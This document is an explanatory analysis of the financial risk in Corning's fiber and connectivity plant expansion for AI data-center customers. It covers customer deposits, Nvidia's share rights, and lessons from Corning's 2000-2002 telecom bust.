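Suppose a plant costs $1 billion and a customer agrees to buy $4 billion of its products. The customer pays a non-refundable deposit of $500 million, which Corning credits evenly over the order. Materials, wages and other running costs take 60% of the sales price. The table shows Corning's gain or loss after paying for the plant, ignoring interest and taxes and assuming nobody else uses the capacity.

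| Share of the order that the customer buys | With the deposit | Without a deposit |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | $600 million gain | $600 million gain |
| Half | $50 million gain | $200 million loss |
| None | $500 million loss | $1 billion loss |

If the customer buys everything it promised, the deposit makes no difference to Corning's total. If the customer buys half, Corning keeps the unused $250 million, which turns a loss into a small gain. If the customer buys nothing, Corning still loses half the cost of the plant. A legally binding minimum purchase would protect Corning further, because Corning could demand payment for products the customer did not take.

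At the end of June, Corning held $2.71 billion in customer advances it had yet to work off, more than the roughly $2.0 billion it expects to spend on buildings and equipment this year. In 2000, by contrast, it raised about $4.6 billion by selling shares and also borrowed money, so shareholders and lenders carried most of the risk.

Corning's large agreements protect it to different degrees. Meta's is worth "up to" $6 billion through 2030, so that figure is a maximum. Verizon's covers a specific quantity, averaging 21.5 million km of fiber a year through 2032, or nearly 40% of what the world bought in 2002.

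AT&T and Amazon have also signed multibillion-dollar agreements. Ed Schlesinger, Corning's finance chief, described its long-term agreements in general as sharing "the cost and risk of expansions", but the announcements do not include the amount each customer has paid in advance.

### What happens if a customer cuts its orders?

If one customer cuts its orders during a shortage, Corning should have little trouble selling the capacity to another, and it may keep part of the deposit. But a connector designed for one company's switches would be harder to sell to others than ordinary fiber.

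In a general slump, however, the other buyers would cut back too. No customer accounted for more than 10% of Corning's sales in 2002, but this did not protect the company, because most of its large telecommunications customers reduced their purchases at the same time.

Customers may not honor signed orders in a slump. Corning said major buyers of its photonic products canceled orders in the second quarter of 2001. The company has more contracts and cash behind its orders now, but it would still have to decide whether to enforce a contract against a hyperscaler it hopes to supply for decades. It might instead agree to later deliveries, which would keep the customer but leave the plant underused.

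Falling prices would add to the pressure. Fiber prices have multiplied since 2025, and manufacturers in several countries are expanding. If the market price halved, a customer that had agreed to pay close to today's prices would pay about twice as much as a rival without a contract. Corning has not published its prices or explained how they can change, so outsiders can't tell how large this risk is.

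The hyperscalers' strong balance sheets make them less likely to leave Corning's bills unpaid, but do less to stop them from postponing orders. Unpaid bills were a small part of Corning's trouble in the last bust. At the end of 2002, it had set aside about $59 million for customers who might not pay, while its telecommunications sales had fallen by $2.8 billion in a year.

Nvidia's supply agreement seems to end in December 2029. If new fiber capacity opened in May 2028, the later end of the usual range, the agreement would cover only about its first 19 months. Verizon's order runs three years longer, but a fiber plant can operate for decades, as Wilmington and Concord have. The current agreements would therefore expire early in a new plant's life, and Corning would have to find buyers for its output after that.

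### Does Nvidia's share purchase protect Corning?

The $500 million that Nvidia paid for share rights gives Corning cash but no assurance of orders. Corning keeps the money however much Nvidia buys and never has to deduct it from Nvidia's bills. In that respect it is better for Corning than a deposit of the same size, although Corning's other shareholders give up about 0.35% of the company.

But Nvidia also keeps its rights to those shares whether or not it buys any fiber. A deposit gives a customer a reason to keep ordering, because the customer loses whatever part of the deposit it doesn't use. The $1.0 billion deposit that almost certainly came from Nvidia is therefore the part of the deal most like Corning's arrangements with other customers.

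Corning would probably not receive the further $2.7 billion in a slump, when it would need the money most, because Nvidia has a reason to pay only if Corning's shares rise above $180.

Selling shares in a boom can still help a company survive the downturn that follows. In November 2000 Corning sold 34.5 million shares for about $2.4 billion, or roughly $70 each. In August 2001 it sold 14.2 million for $225 million, about $16 each. The money from the first sale helped Corning end 2002 with $2.1 billion in cash and short-term investments, despite its losses. Nvidia's $500 million gives Corning similar but smaller protection.

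### How close is the comparison with 2000?

Corning is taking a smaller risk relative to its size than it did in 2000 and 2001, when its capital spending was 21% and 29% of sales. This year's $2.0 billion will be about 10% of sales, and customers are paying for part of it.

Corning is also less dependent on one market than it was in 2000. Telecommunications provided 75% of its sales then, while optical products provide 47% now. According to Asianet Newsable, Weeks told CNBC that most of Corning's revenue comes from major hyperscalers. He probably meant one part of the business, since all optical products, including those for phone companies, make up less than half of total sales.

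Corning's telecommunications sales fell by 69% between 2000 and 2002, and its total sales fell by 54%. If optical sales fell by 69% from their third-quarter rate and the other businesses held steady, Corning would lose about a third of its total sales.

This advantage could disappear if the growth plan succeeds. If optical products provide all the growth in sales to $40 billion, they would make up about 73% of sales, almost as much as telecommunications did in 2000. If optical sales then fell by the same 69%, Corning would lose half its total sales.

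Customers also use fiber differently now. Phone companies laid many more strands than they needed at first, because digging a trench costs far more than adding glass to it. When their money ran out, they could use the spare strands instead of buying new ones. Data-center operators buy most of their short links for GPUs they are about to install, so they should have less idle fiber to fall back on. Routes between data centers are more like the old phone networks, and operators may well be adding spare strands there.

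In the last bust, phone companies needed less fiber because they learned to send more colors of light down each strand. Technical change could also reduce demand for glass fiber in AI clusters, through faster lanes, multicolor links or short links made of plastic fiber. An optical scale-up network would increase demand, though Nvidia may not introduce one in large volumes before 2028.

The closest similarity to 2000 is that Corning's customers depend on a shared expectation. Back then, they assumed internet traffic would soon fill their networks. Amazon, Meta and the other hyperscalers now assume AI will earn enough to pay for their data centers, and Nvidia's chip sales depend on the same assumption. Verizon and AT&T reduce Corning's risk somewhat because they also need fiber for homes and mobile networks, but part of their new demand comes from connecting data centers.

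These companies could cut back even if AI use keeps growing. Internet use kept growing after 2000, and Corning noted in its report for 2002 that demand for bandwidth was still rising. Fiber sales collapsed anyway, because carriers had already built more than they could use or finance. Sales of new equipment depend on how fast customers expand, so they can fall sharply when growth slows. If a company adds 100,000 GPUs one year and 50,000 the next, it needs only half as much new fiber in the second year, even though it has more GPUs than ever.

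Weeks told CNBC that he was "quite bullish on AI demand over the long term" but expected volatility. He could be right about both, as was the case with the internet, and a fiber manufacturer can still lose a lot of money before the long-term demand arrives.

### What would a slump do to the three plants?

The three plants would be cheap to cancel if Corning has done little work on them. Corning postponed its Oklahoma City plant six months after announcing it and canceled it 13 months later. In 2002, Corning wrote down $107 million for abandoned fiber and cable projects, mainly that plant and the Concord expansion. The write-down was small compared with its other losses because much of the construction had never happened.

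Once the plants are open, the risk will depend on what they make. If they mostly produce connectivity products, as Nvidia's December statement suggests, Corning will have less money tied up in furnaces and drawing towers that are hard to use for anything else. Corning's hardware and equipment sales, which include connectors, also fell only 46% between 2000 and 2002, while its fiber and cable sales fell 70%. But the hardware and equipment business relied partly on cable television companies, while the new plants would rely mainly on data centers.

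Workers could face a greater risk than shareholders, because a company can quickly reduce an assembly plant's output by cutting shifts. In 2001 and 2002, Corning announced plans to cut about 19,000 jobs across its businesses. In another slump, a customer's deposit would compensate Corning for some of the unused capacity but would not replace workers' lost wages.
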